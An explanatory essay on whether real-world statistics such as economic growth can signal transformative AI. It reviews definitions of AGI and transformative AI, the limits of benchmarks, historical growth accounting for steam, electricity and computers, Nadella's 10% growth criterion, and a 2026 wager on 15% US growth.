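# Real-world outcomes as indicators of transformative AI

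## What an outcome milestone is and what it has to show

Researchers mostly measure artificial intelligence (AI) with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that are run under controlled conditions and scored by a set rule. An outcome milestone is a threshold for a statistic about the world outside the laboratory, such as a growth rate, a death rate or the number of new drugs that regulators approve in a year. Whoever proposes one predicts that the statistic will cross the threshold only if AI has reached some level.

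GPQA, a typical benchmark from late 2023, consists of self-contained, graduate-level science questions chosen so that a person cannot answer them just by searching the web. Anyone with access to a model can run it in an afternoon, and the score describes only that model. An example of an outcome milestone is economic growth of ten per cent a year, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed in 2025. Statisticians need months to compile a growth rate, and it depends on what millions of people did with the model, as well as on interest rates, harvests and wars.

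### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The best-known definition is OpenAI's, from 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system could, for example, keep a company's books, draft its contracts and write its software unsupervised and better than the staff, along with much of the other work in the economy. In *agi (disambiguation)*, published on jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun finds an earlier version of this idea in the "employment test" of the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Sun sees definitions shifting over 75 years towards what can be measured and achieved, ending with a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly tied AGI to $100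 billion in profits.

Transformative AI is a rival term, and it picks out a system by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Roughly, it is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the coming of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky admitted that this left a great deal to judgment and added a longer definition, under which AI qualifies in any of these ways:

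- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about what a human costs.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

A system could be transformative without being general. Karnofsky's example is AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while lacking many other human abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly objects that labels such as "human-level AI" and AGI imply that only human-like or very general systems deserve most of the concern. People also apply "transformative"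 to much smaller changes, and Open Philanthropy published a separate note to clarify that it meant an extremely large one.

Karnofsky's short version requires that the transition happens, but the clause about jobs and wages in the longer one covers only what AI could do and at what price. A system might therefore satisfy that clause without being used.

Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, quantified the idea in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describing software that makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra explained to Docker (2022), in *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, that the factor of ten comes from history, since growth was roughly 0.1 per cent a year before the Industrial Revolution and roughly 1 per cent after it. Growth is now 2 to 3 per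 cent a year, so another tenfold increase would take it to 20 or 30 per cent.

Cotra's definition requires only that the systems *would* cause this acceleration if their owners sold them in a free market and people used them wherever that was profitable. If the owners instead kept the systems for military advantage, for example, nobody would observe the full growth. This condition is easy to leave out. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) describes the idea simply as AI that drives gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, to grow by about 20 to 30 per cent a year. That version describes an event one could look up, while Cotra's describes a capability, measured by the growth it could cause.

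Cotra's forecast estimated when someone could afford the computation to train a sufficiently capable model, and did not rely on growth figures. A somewhat different definition of transformative AI would probably not have changed this method, according to *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

### Why people look beyond test scores

A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. In a 2026 podcast from Epoch AI, the host said that benchmarks usually last months, and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, estimated that GPQA lasted about two years, until the winter of 2025.

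MirrorCode, a newer Epoch benchmark, began to saturate before its release. In each task, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program exactly, using its documentation and a copy that the system can run but whose code it cannot read. Tom Adamczewski, the main developer, meant the benchmark to be really hard, but by the time of the podcast, AI systems had already saturated many of the early tasks. They had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines that converts formatted text into web pages, which Adamczewski guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks.

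Developers can also train for a test. Top scores bring money and reputation, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that people chase them without good scientific reason. Test questions leak into training data, models overfit to the test, and real applications are more varied than the test was. None of this requires cheating. Burnham pointed out that even a secret benchmark is vulnerable, because a laboratory may happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble it. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control.

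Benchmark scores can rise without a matching rise in real-world use. Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted much bigger effects on the economy and society than had occurred by the time models got half of them right. OpenAI built another benchmark, GDPval, from self-contained professional tasks, and hoped it would be a leading indicator of automation. Adamczewski concluded that the productivity statistics had not followed the scores.

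Burnham thought this was too much to expect of a test. A high score on GPQA shows that a model can answer questions like those in GPQA, and one on GDPval shows that people can give it a task of less than a day if they supply all the documents, but neither test covers a whole job. Burnham also thought Adamczewski was underrating AI's effects, given how much money investors and customers had put into it by then.

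Both trust a score as evidence about tasks very like the ones in the test, and they disagree only about how far beyond those tasks anyone can safely extrapolate. Another benchmark would not obviously settle that, because at the time of the podcast two tests of paid digital work gave opposite impressions. GDPval was close to saturation, while the best systems were failing badly on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real commissions from the freelancing site Upwork. In one case the client wanted the Superman logo and the AI delivered an unrecognisable blob.

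Better tests would help. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) starts from the same mismatch, that people want AI able to do arbitrary human jobs but evaluate it on narrow tasks. One of its proposed remedies is to train a system only on material from before a certain date and test whether it can produce work equivalent to what humans produced afterwards, such as the paper that introduced Bitcoin. This rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show what happens when a bank or a hospital tries to use the system.

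### From a model to a published figure

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) sketches how developers might automate telephone customer service with the methods available at the time. They would train a language model on a large body of web text, then on transcripts until it could predict a human agent's replies. They would feed it live transcripts, turn its replies into speech, and keep a person ready to step in. They would then use ratings from customers and supervisors to improve it. If the model came to handle calls as well as an average agent, a benchmark could detect that capability the same week.

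A capable model still has to be built into a product. Customer service software, for example, needs access to customers' accounts, permission to issue refunds, and a way to detect requests it can't handle. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time may do very well on a test but still be too unreliable for a bank. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave travel booking as an example in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025): it is trivial for a person, and models at the time could do many of the steps, but no useful booking agent was on the market.

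Next, firms have to adopt the product. Some have years left on a contract with an outside call centre. Others wait for a regulator to decide who is liable when the software gives bad advice. Firms that buy it may at first give it to existing staff as an aid, which saves perhaps a minute a call. The larger gain comes from reorganising the work so that software answers routine calls, staff handle disputes, and someone uses the transcripts to fix the problems that made customers ring. Economists call this whole process diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households together with the changes in work needed to use it. It can stall at any point because managers have other priorities.

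Outcomes such as shorter queues, cheaper service and perhaps fewer human agents appear only at this stage. Some effects could go in either direction, since people may call more often once somebody answers promptly. Cotra notes that automating a given share of human work should cut employment by much less than that share, because new technology creates new work. Machines now do most of the work that people did in 1500, which was mainly farming, with little long-run effect on the share of people who can find a job.

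The outcome then has to show up in a published statistic, and the effect of a single application may be too small. Suppose, for illustration, that answering calls accounts for 0.5% of an economy's spending and that the software eventually does it for half the cost. The saving is 0.25% of output. If the software takes ten years to spread, that adds 0.025 percentage points a year to growth, far too little to see in a figure that statistical agencies routinely revise by several times as much. The shorter queues barely add to measured output, because nobody pays separately for them.

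### Attribution, lag and manipulation

An outcome milestone has to survive three questions, and the customer-service example raises all of them.

Attribution means finding out how much of a change AI caused, compared with what would have happened without it. Near the start of the chain this is feasible, since a company can give the software to half its call centres and compare them with the rest. At the far end it is very hard, because many other things affect the growth rate and there is no world economy without AI to compare with. Large technological transitions may not have a single cause. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that steam power alone was not enough to produce an industrial revolution, since the Roman Empire had steam power and did not industrialise.

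Lag is the time between an AI system being able to do something and the effect appearing in published figures. Every stage of the chain adds to it. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. They were general-purpose technologies, meaning that people used them across most of the economy, kept improving them and built further inventions on them. If AI is like them, a milestone in the growth statistics could arrive long after the capability it is supposed to indicate.

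An outcome milestone is open to manipulation if an interested party can easily alter the figure or the definition without the underlying change. Narayanan and Kapoor note that declaring AGI might support a company's valuation, increase its market share, and make hiring easier. Goodhart's law applies to outcomes as well as to tests, but some outcomes are easier to manipulate than others. A company has some discretion over when and how it records its own revenue but none over a country's output. The number of scientific papers isn't a laboratory's own figure, but it is still easy to inflate because anyone can write more papers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that definitions like OpenAI's reduce social and scientific questions to economic metrics. Replacing test scores with GDP (the value of everything an economy produces) would still give the field a narrow target.

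In general, measures close to the model are quick and have a clear cause, but developers can train for them. Measures far down the chain are mostly hard to train for, but they take longer and their causes are less certain.

Failures on these tests produce two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when the world meets a milestone without the capability. For example, a regulator that loosens its rules can raise the number of drug approvals, and an economy rebounding from a deep slump can grow very fast for a year. A false negative occurs when the capability exists but the milestone remains unmet. This would happen if owners reserved their systems for military use, as in Cotra's case, or if a country banned the software from its call centres. Because of lag, false negatives are normal for a while, even when everything is going well.

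### The objection from hindsight

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic complaint about definitions of AGI, which they sort by whether they refer to a system's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled settings. They find problems with all three. Internals, such as whether a system really understands or reasons, are hard to observe. Behaviour is in practice measured by benchmarks, which encourage developers to build for the benchmark. They care about impact, and so they call OpenAI's definition, outperforming people at most valuable work, potentially very useful. But whether AI meets that definition depends on what institutions permit as much as on the software. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They say society should not and will not, so no AI can fully do that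 job, whatever its abilities. And until a system has spread through the economy, nobody knows whether it could have automated the work. Anyone who defines AGI by impact can therefore recognise it only in retrospect, too late to help anticipate the impact.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had already taken the other approach, judging a system's potential rather than its deployment. Under its rule, it is enough that a system demonstrably can do the required tasks at the required standard, because requiring deployment would bring in legal and social obstacles unrelated to the technology. This avoids the problem of the medical researcher, but it means relying on tests again, with the weaknesses that Adamczewski and others describe.

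Outcome milestones can have uses other than warning, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they give poor warning. Annual growth figures would come too late to alert a government to a dangerous system. Narayanan and Kapoor call for separate early-warning systems for the risk that AI begins to improve itself without limit.

A late indicator can test forecasts, and existing forecasts disagree. Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI at 2050, and by 2022 Cotra had moved it to about 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects to unfold over decades, as with earlier technologies, and doubt that growth will accelerate dramatically. A few years of data would be enough to distinguish world economic growth of 3 per cent from growth of 25 per cent, even with sloppy attribution. The sceptics also accept a qualitative change in the growth rate as a good proxy for whatever fundamental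 change in the economy one cares about. A rise from 3 to 4 per cent would probably be compatible with both camps' views.

Late evidence can also correct earlier judgments. Adamczewski changed his mind about what a score of 50 per cent on GPQA meant because he could compare it with what then happened in the economy. That comparison gave him his reason to design the next test differently.

Because of Cotra's condition, though, fast growth would be stronger evidence for transformative AI than ordinary growth would be against it. A sustained rate of 20 per cent would be hard to explain without something transformative. An ordinary rate by itself would leave open whether the systems are incapable, capable but still spreading, or capable but withheld from use. Telling these apart requires knowing how widely people are using AI, and for what.

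## How steam, electricity and computers appeared in productivity statistics

Steam, electricity and computers all succeeded, so historians can check how well and how late each one showed up in growth figures. They usually use growth accounting, which the economist Robert Solow developed in 1957. It splits growth in an economy's output into a part due to more work, a part due to more equipment and buildings (capital), and a remainder.

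Growth accountants weight the growth of each input by its share of national income:

output growth = (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth) + residual

The residual, called total factor productivity (TFP), captures everything the other two terms leave out, including better techniques, better organisation and measurement error.

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that British output grew by 2.4 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873. Capital grew by about 2.25 per cent a year and, with a weight of 0.4, accounts for 0.90 points of that growth. Labour grew by about 1.25 per cent a year and, with a weight of 0.6, accounts for 0.75 points, which leaves a residual of 0.75 points.

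The weights depend on the assumption that markets are competitive. In a competitive market, firms keep buying a kind of machine until the last one earns only what the same money would earn elsewhere, so the machines' earnings are a fair measure of what they add.

Economists estimate a single technology's contribution to growth by treating it as its own kind of capital. Between 1870 and 1910, income from factory and mine steam engines made up about 2.2 per cent of British national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Steam power also became cheaper, with the annual cost of a horsepower falling from £7.90 in 1870 to £4.00 in 1910, in 1900 prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910, this saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, the saving adds another 0.05 points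 a year, so the engines' total contribution was about 0.14 points a year.

In this arithmetic, a technology can grow very fast and still add little to measured growth when its share of income is tiny. Crafts cautions that the sum does not show how much slower growth would have been without steam, since engine owners would have put their money into something else, perhaps more water wheels. The sum also leaves out spillovers, the gains that a technology brings to people who never paid for it, which end up in the residual, mixed with everything else.

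### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty-one years later, British steam engines had only just drawn level with water power, at about 160,000 horsepower each, and made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. Crafts's estimates of steam's contribution to the growth of British output per worker, in percentage points a year, are these:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
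|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts (2004, *Economic Journal*) estimates that steam's contribution to productivity growth peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. The coal needed for the same amount of work fell from about 30 pounds before Watt to 12.5 with his design, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-19th century and 2 in the early 20th. In Manchester, the cost of steam power hardly changed between 1800 and the late 1830s, and a water wheel remained the sensible choice for many uses. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used practically none.

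Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI is a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Between 1780 and 1831, British output grew by only 1.7 per cent a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.3 per cent, so someone looking for very fast growth would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Historians also took a long time to settle these numbers. As late as 1981, the standard estimate was that TFP growth surged to 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, but later research found no such surge.

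Spillovers probably added little to steam's contribution to productivity growth in the early period. The big advances in textile machinery came from inventors working with other sources of power, and canals had made Birmingham and Manchester possible before the railways. Spillovers may have mattered more after 1850, because better engines allowed bigger and more concentrated factories, but this would only raise the late peak in steam's contribution.

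### Electricity

In 1882 Thomas Edison's first central power stations began selling electricity in London and New York, and a factory probably first ran machinery on it the following year. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the Stanford economic historian Paul David used what followed as a parallel for computers. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machines in American factories, and an observer in 1900 could have complained that dynamos were a common sight but had not shown up in the productivity figures.

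*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains what factories had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned steel or iron shafts that ran the length of every floor just below the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

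At first, factory owners just swapped the engine for a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one electric motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts. The owners could now draw power from a dam some distance away, but little had changed inside the mill. Later, engineers gave each group of machines a short shaft and its own motor. Finally they put a separate motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive.

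Unit drive removed the heavy overhead shafts, so firms could build single-storey factories with lighter walls and roofs. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials stopped travelling back and forth, and could alter one department without shutting down the rest. But these benefits came mainly in new factories, and owners had little reason to scrap old ones that still worked. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003), adoption gained real momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when the price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

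Productivity growth jumped in the same decade. TFP in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, after some thirty years of growth below 1 per cent a year. The acceleration reached 13 of the 14 major industry groups, as one would expect from a general cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital.

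David statistically attributed roughly half of the acceleration to the growth in electric motors. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and that laws of 1920 and 1924 kept it from resuming, so hourly industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier in hiring and workers changed jobs less often. These changes suited electrified factories, where a careless operator could disrupt a whole line, and David and Wright think the labour changes and electrification reinforced each other. If so, their effects cannot be cleanly separated, and the growth rate alone does not show how much electrification contributed.

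### Computers

The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox, or productivity paradox. Companies had spent billions on computers while American productivity growth fell sharply. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) gives total factor productivity growth of about 1.45 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966 and 0.04 per cent from 1966 to 1989.

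The Federal Reserve economists Oliner and Sichel (1994) concluded in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* that there was no productivity puzzle, only unrealistic expectations, because computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to add much to growth. According to their later figures in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year in the first half of the 1990s, but its share of income averaged only 1.4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

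Oliner and Sichel could not observe that 1.4 per cent directly, and their estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. They began with the return that all capital earned after costs, about 4 per cent in 1997. Personal computers also wore out or went out of use at about 30 per cent a year and lost another 34 per cent of their value as better models arrived. To be worth buying, a computer therefore had to earn the sum of these rates, 68 per cent of its price, each year. They multiplied rates like this by the value of the computers in use and divided by total income.

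David did not think computers' small share resolved the paradox. It explains why they added little to productivity growth, but not why the rest of that growth fell to almost nothing. Economists had offered three kinds of answer: the statistics were wrong, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the change was real but would take decades because it required new skills, equipment and ways of organising firms. David held the last view and thought a strong resurgence in productivity growth was possible but not certain.

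Output per hour in American business outside farming grew about 1.6 per cent a year in the first half of the 1990s and nearly 2.7 per cent a year in the second half. Oliner and Sichel attributed almost half a percentage point of that increase to firms' growing use of information technology and another quarter of a point to greater efficiency in making computers and their chips, which together accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration.

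Other economists looked at the same years and got very different answers for the use of computer hardware alone:

- Karl Whelan found more than 0.8 points of growth a year, by assuming that old computers stay fully productive until firms discard them.
- Oliner and Sichel found about 0.6.
- Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) found 0.46. They measured a broader economy that includes the value of living in one's own house, so business computers weigh less in it.
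- Michael Kiley found a negative contribution since the mid-1970s, by counting the disruption that new computers cause as a cost.

Robert Gordon attributed all of the acceleration in trend productivity to making computers and none of it to using them, though his estimate changed when the government revised its data. These economists disagreed about how computers age, what to count as output, and how long installation costs last. Official data do not settle these questions, and none of the economists made an obvious mistake.

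Then the surge faded. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) estimates that information technology contributed 0.64 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2004 to 2012, slightly less than from 1974 to 1995. One reason was that companies moved production abroad. The share of American business output that came from making computers, communication equipment and chips fell by more than 70 per cent from its peak in 2000, so American figures no longer captured part of the technology's contribution, although Americans still used it. Byrne and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the revolution was not over. They also thought the official index of microprocessor prices had understated how fast chips were getting cheaper. A later estimate by David Byrne and Carol Corrado, summarised in ITIF (2016), puts the contribution for 2004 to 2014 at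 1.4 points a year, more than double the 2013 paper's estimate for 2004 to 2012.

The productivity paradox Solow described in 1987 was smaller than it seemed. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, by Crafts, reproduces revised figures from Oliner and Sichel for 1974 to 1990, in which the use and production of information technology account for half of annual growth in American output per hour, or 0.68 of 1.36 percentage points. Steam contributed less than 0.68 points in every period. The American data adjust for improvements in computer quality, which nobody can do as well for steam engines, but Crafts puts the effect of the adjustment at roughly 0.2 points, not enough to reverse the ranking. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers so soon.

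### Output that the statistics miss

In 2017, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson revisited the productivity paradox with AI in mind. They listed four possible explanations: false hopes, mismeasurement, redistribution and slow implementation (quoted in DeLong 2017, *Should-Read*). They considered slow implementation the most likely, and then showed that implementation lags and mismeasurement are partly the same thing.

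To use a general-purpose technology well, firms have to invent new processes, products and business models and train people for them. This work is an investment, because it takes working time now and raises output later, but unlike a new building, most of it never appears in the national accounts. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign the business around new software, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the firm has also produced a better way of working. The next year all 100 employees return to their usual jobs and make 115 units. Statisticians see the same staff and no new equipment, so they record the whole increase as higher productivity, although part of it is the return on the previous year's investment.

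Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named after its shape in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Measured growth is too low while firms build up these hidden assets and too high while they benefit from them. The error in the growth rate disappears in the long run, once investment and the accumulated assets grow at the same pace.

The hidden assets can be estimated from share prices because investors pay for them (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019). If a company's shares are worth far more than its buildings, machines and software, the excess suggests the value of its other assets. After an adjustment for intangibles related to computers and software, American TFP was 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017. The 2018 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues puts the gap at 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004,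 so the official figures understated growth by roughly 0.3 points a year in between. The same paper found that the effects of AI itself were small but growing.

The method can overstate investment in better ways of working, because share prices also rise when investors are too hopeful or when a company has few competitors. This matters a good deal for AI, where expectations are high. A J-curve is also hard to recognise from its bottom, because a firm whose redesign will fail has the same dip in its figures as a firm whose redesign will succeed. David had warned that people spend resources on blind alleys in such transitions.

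Kiley's negative estimate comes from counting the same disruption purely as lost output. Oliner and Sichel objected that the costs of training users and maintaining systems continue after the boom in computer buying ends. This objection also applies to the J-curve, because some of what looks like one-off investment may be a permanent running cost.

Price indices are another source of error, because statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality, output looks smaller than it was. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus estimated the size of this error for artificial light. He tracked the price of a lumen-hour, a unit that takes account of a lamp's brightness and how long it burns, whereas conventional indices tracked the prices of goods such as candles, kerosene and electricity.

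A thousand lumen-hours cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. Over the same period, a conventional index would have shown the price of lighting rising three- to fivefold. Nordhaus estimates that conventional methods overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, or more than 3.5 per cent a year. Much of the error arose when progress was greatest, because an index that follows the price of kerosene and then the price of electricity leaves out the gain from switching between them.

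Light is an extreme case, and statisticians have since become better at adjusting for quality, but they do not all do it the same way. Crafts cites data in which American computer prices fell 7 to 9 percentage points a year faster than British ones from 1979 to 1994, largely because American statisticians adjusted for quality and British ones used traditional methods. The same problem arises when the price of an AI subscription stays the same while the model improves.

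### What an observer would have concluded at the time

In Britain in 1830, an economist with modern methods but only productivity figures to go on would have estimated that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth and dismissed it, even though the Liverpool and Manchester railway opened that year. In the United States before the First World War, electricity would have looked like a disappointment after three decades of commercial use. By 1929 the economist would have recognised its importance, but would probably also have credited it with productivity gains caused by rising labour costs. In 1987 the economist would have agreed with Solow that computers were not showing up in the productivity statistics. In 1999 the economist would have concluded that growth had risen permanently, but the faster growth lasted only about five more years. In 2012 the economist might have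 declared the computer revolution finished, as Gordon more or less did.

Most of these assessments were made too early and were too low. Even so, weak early figures for AI are poor evidence of whether strong ones will follow. Steam, electricity and computers are famous because they succeeded, and a technology that never amounted to much would also have had weak figures at the start.

The delay could also be shorter for AI. Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and productivity growth picked up about 15 years after the personal computer appeared in the early 1980s. (Counting from the first business computers of the 1950s gives about 40 years again, so the trend depends on the starting date.) Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, likewise calls the lag substantial for steam and electricity but not for computing. The University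 of Sussex's summary of that research, *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, gives three causes of delay: the technology improves in small steps, the equipment gets cheaper only gradually, and firms need time to reorganise. AI models improve quickly and run on computers and networks that firms already have, which weakens the first two causes.

The need to reorganise factories delayed the gains from electrification, and firms adopting AI still need to reorganise. *Artificial intelligence and employment*, an essay on whether AI will break with earlier episodes of automation, concludes that AI's adoption rate is unlikely to differ much from historical experience. Syverson's *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on Byrne and colleagues' paper, notes that productivity growth during electrification also slowed partway through, at roughly the same stage as the computer-era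 slowdown of 2004 to 2012, and then accelerated again. If computers follow the same pattern, a slowdown after a surge is weak evidence that the gains have ended.

AI could differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in its effect on research and in how much human labour it replaces. An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) describes AI as a general-purpose technology that is also a new method of invention, which could raise growth by speeding up research, though tracing discoveries back to their causes is hard. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, finds that general-purpose technologies typically transform societies very gradually, but argues that AI would probably bring unusually profound change if it replaced human labour in most domains.

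Growth accounting weights the growth of each input by its share of income. Steam engines never earned much more than 2 per cent of British income, and a technology with that small a share has to grow very fast to add even one percentage point to growth. Labour had a weight of 60 per cent in the British accounts. Software that in effect adds to the number of workers would get that much larger weight, and forecasts of very fast AI-driven growth depend on something like this happening. If AI remains a tool that people work with, the record of steam, electricity and computers is the better guide.

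## Ten per cent economic growth as a sign of AGI

At an investment firm's annual meeting in Seattle in 2025, Satya Nadella said he would consider AGI to have arrived "when, say, the developed world is growing at 10%", which he thought might have been the peak rate of the Industrial Revolution (GeekWire, 2025). American GDP had grown by 2.8 per cent in 2024. Microsoft was spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Nadella said that society's permission to invest on that scale should come from productivity gains that show up in economic growth.

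The comparison of ten per cent growth with the Industrial Revolution is wrong. British output grew by only 1.7 to 2.4 per cent a year, and income per person grew more slowly still. Nadella's threshold is roughly four times Britain's growth rate in the railway age. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) quotes the economist Steven Landsburg, who puts early growth in Western incomes at about three-quarters of a per cent a year.

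In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, Tamay Besiroglu points out that double-digit growth has happened many times in economies that were catching up with richer ones, China being the biggest example. Such a country can copy existing machines and methods and move farmers into factories. Nadella removes this false positive by limiting the test to the developed world, since the richest countries have nobody to copy.

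But Nadella did not say how long the growth has to last. In the second quarter of 2021, American output was about 12 per cent higher than a year earlier, because lockdowns had closed much of the economy the previous spring. If a single quarter is enough, the United States passed the test more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

### The 2026 growth bet

Five people closed that gap, and several others, when they put money on the question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records what they agreed on the social network X in August 2026. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the bet, and the philosopher William MacAskill answered with terms the same day. They disagree about whether American real GDP per person will rise by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. There are three separate bets, all at the same odds:

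- MacAskill stakes $10,000 on fast growth against Moll's $40,000.
- Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, stakes $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.
- Tom Cohen stakes $25,000 against another $100,000 from Ho.

The bet depends on one quarterly series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The fast-growth side wins as soon as the BEA publishes a qualifying quarter. Moll and Ho win if none has appeared by the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, due in early 2034. If a figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, both sides wait for the BEA's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. Neither side has put money in escrow.

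To qualify, output per person in a quarter must be 15 per cent above its previous peak, meaning the highest figure in any quarter at least a year earlier. Suppose output per person stands at 100, falls to 85 in a deep slump, and is back at 98 a year later. It has grown by 15.3 per cent in a year but is still 2 per cent below the peak, so Moll and Ho would not lose the bet. Without this clause, they could lose because of a rebound from a pandemic.

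The terms MacAskill posted for the bet count only human beings as part of the population. This protects the person betting against him, because measured output per person would collapse if statisticians also counted AI systems, however fast the economy grew.

These terms are hard to manipulate, since none of the five can influence the BEA. They don't require AI to be the cause, so 15 per cent growth from any source would count, though it's hard to think of anything other than AI that could produce such fast growth by 2033.

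### Reading a probability from the odds

Together, the fast-growth side stakes $60,000 to win $240,000. If *p* is the probability of fast growth, its expected gain is 240,000 × *p* − 60,000 × (1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 20 per cent. Anyone who thinks fast growth is more likely than that should want MacAskill's side, and anyone who thinks it is less likely should want Moll's. The bettors' own estimates need not be 20 per cent.

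This calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the winner in either future. But an extra $40,000 would matter less after explosive growth in incomes than after seven years of ordinary growth. If a dollar is worth half as much in the fast-growth future, the $240,000 counts as $120,000, and the break-even probability becomes 60 divided by 180, or 33 per cent. If it is worth a quarter as much, the break-even probability is 50 per cent. So someone who thinks explosive growth has a 30 per cent chance could reasonably refuse the fast side of this bet, and might take the other side.

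The size of the bias depends on growth after the 15 per cent year. If growth then went back to normal, people would be only about 13 per cent richer than otherwise, and the break-even probability would be about 22 per cent. The bias becomes large if fast growth continues, as most people who predict such growth expect. The parties indexed their stakes to consumer prices, but that protects them only against inflation.

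The economist Bryan Caplan tried to deal with this in an earlier bet against the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett by putting both stakes in shares of the S&P 500 index, bought at the price of 27 July 2023. Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet* that $2,000 in cash would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right. Shares might soar in an AI boom, which would make the prize bigger, but the winner would still collect it in a world where almost everyone was rich.

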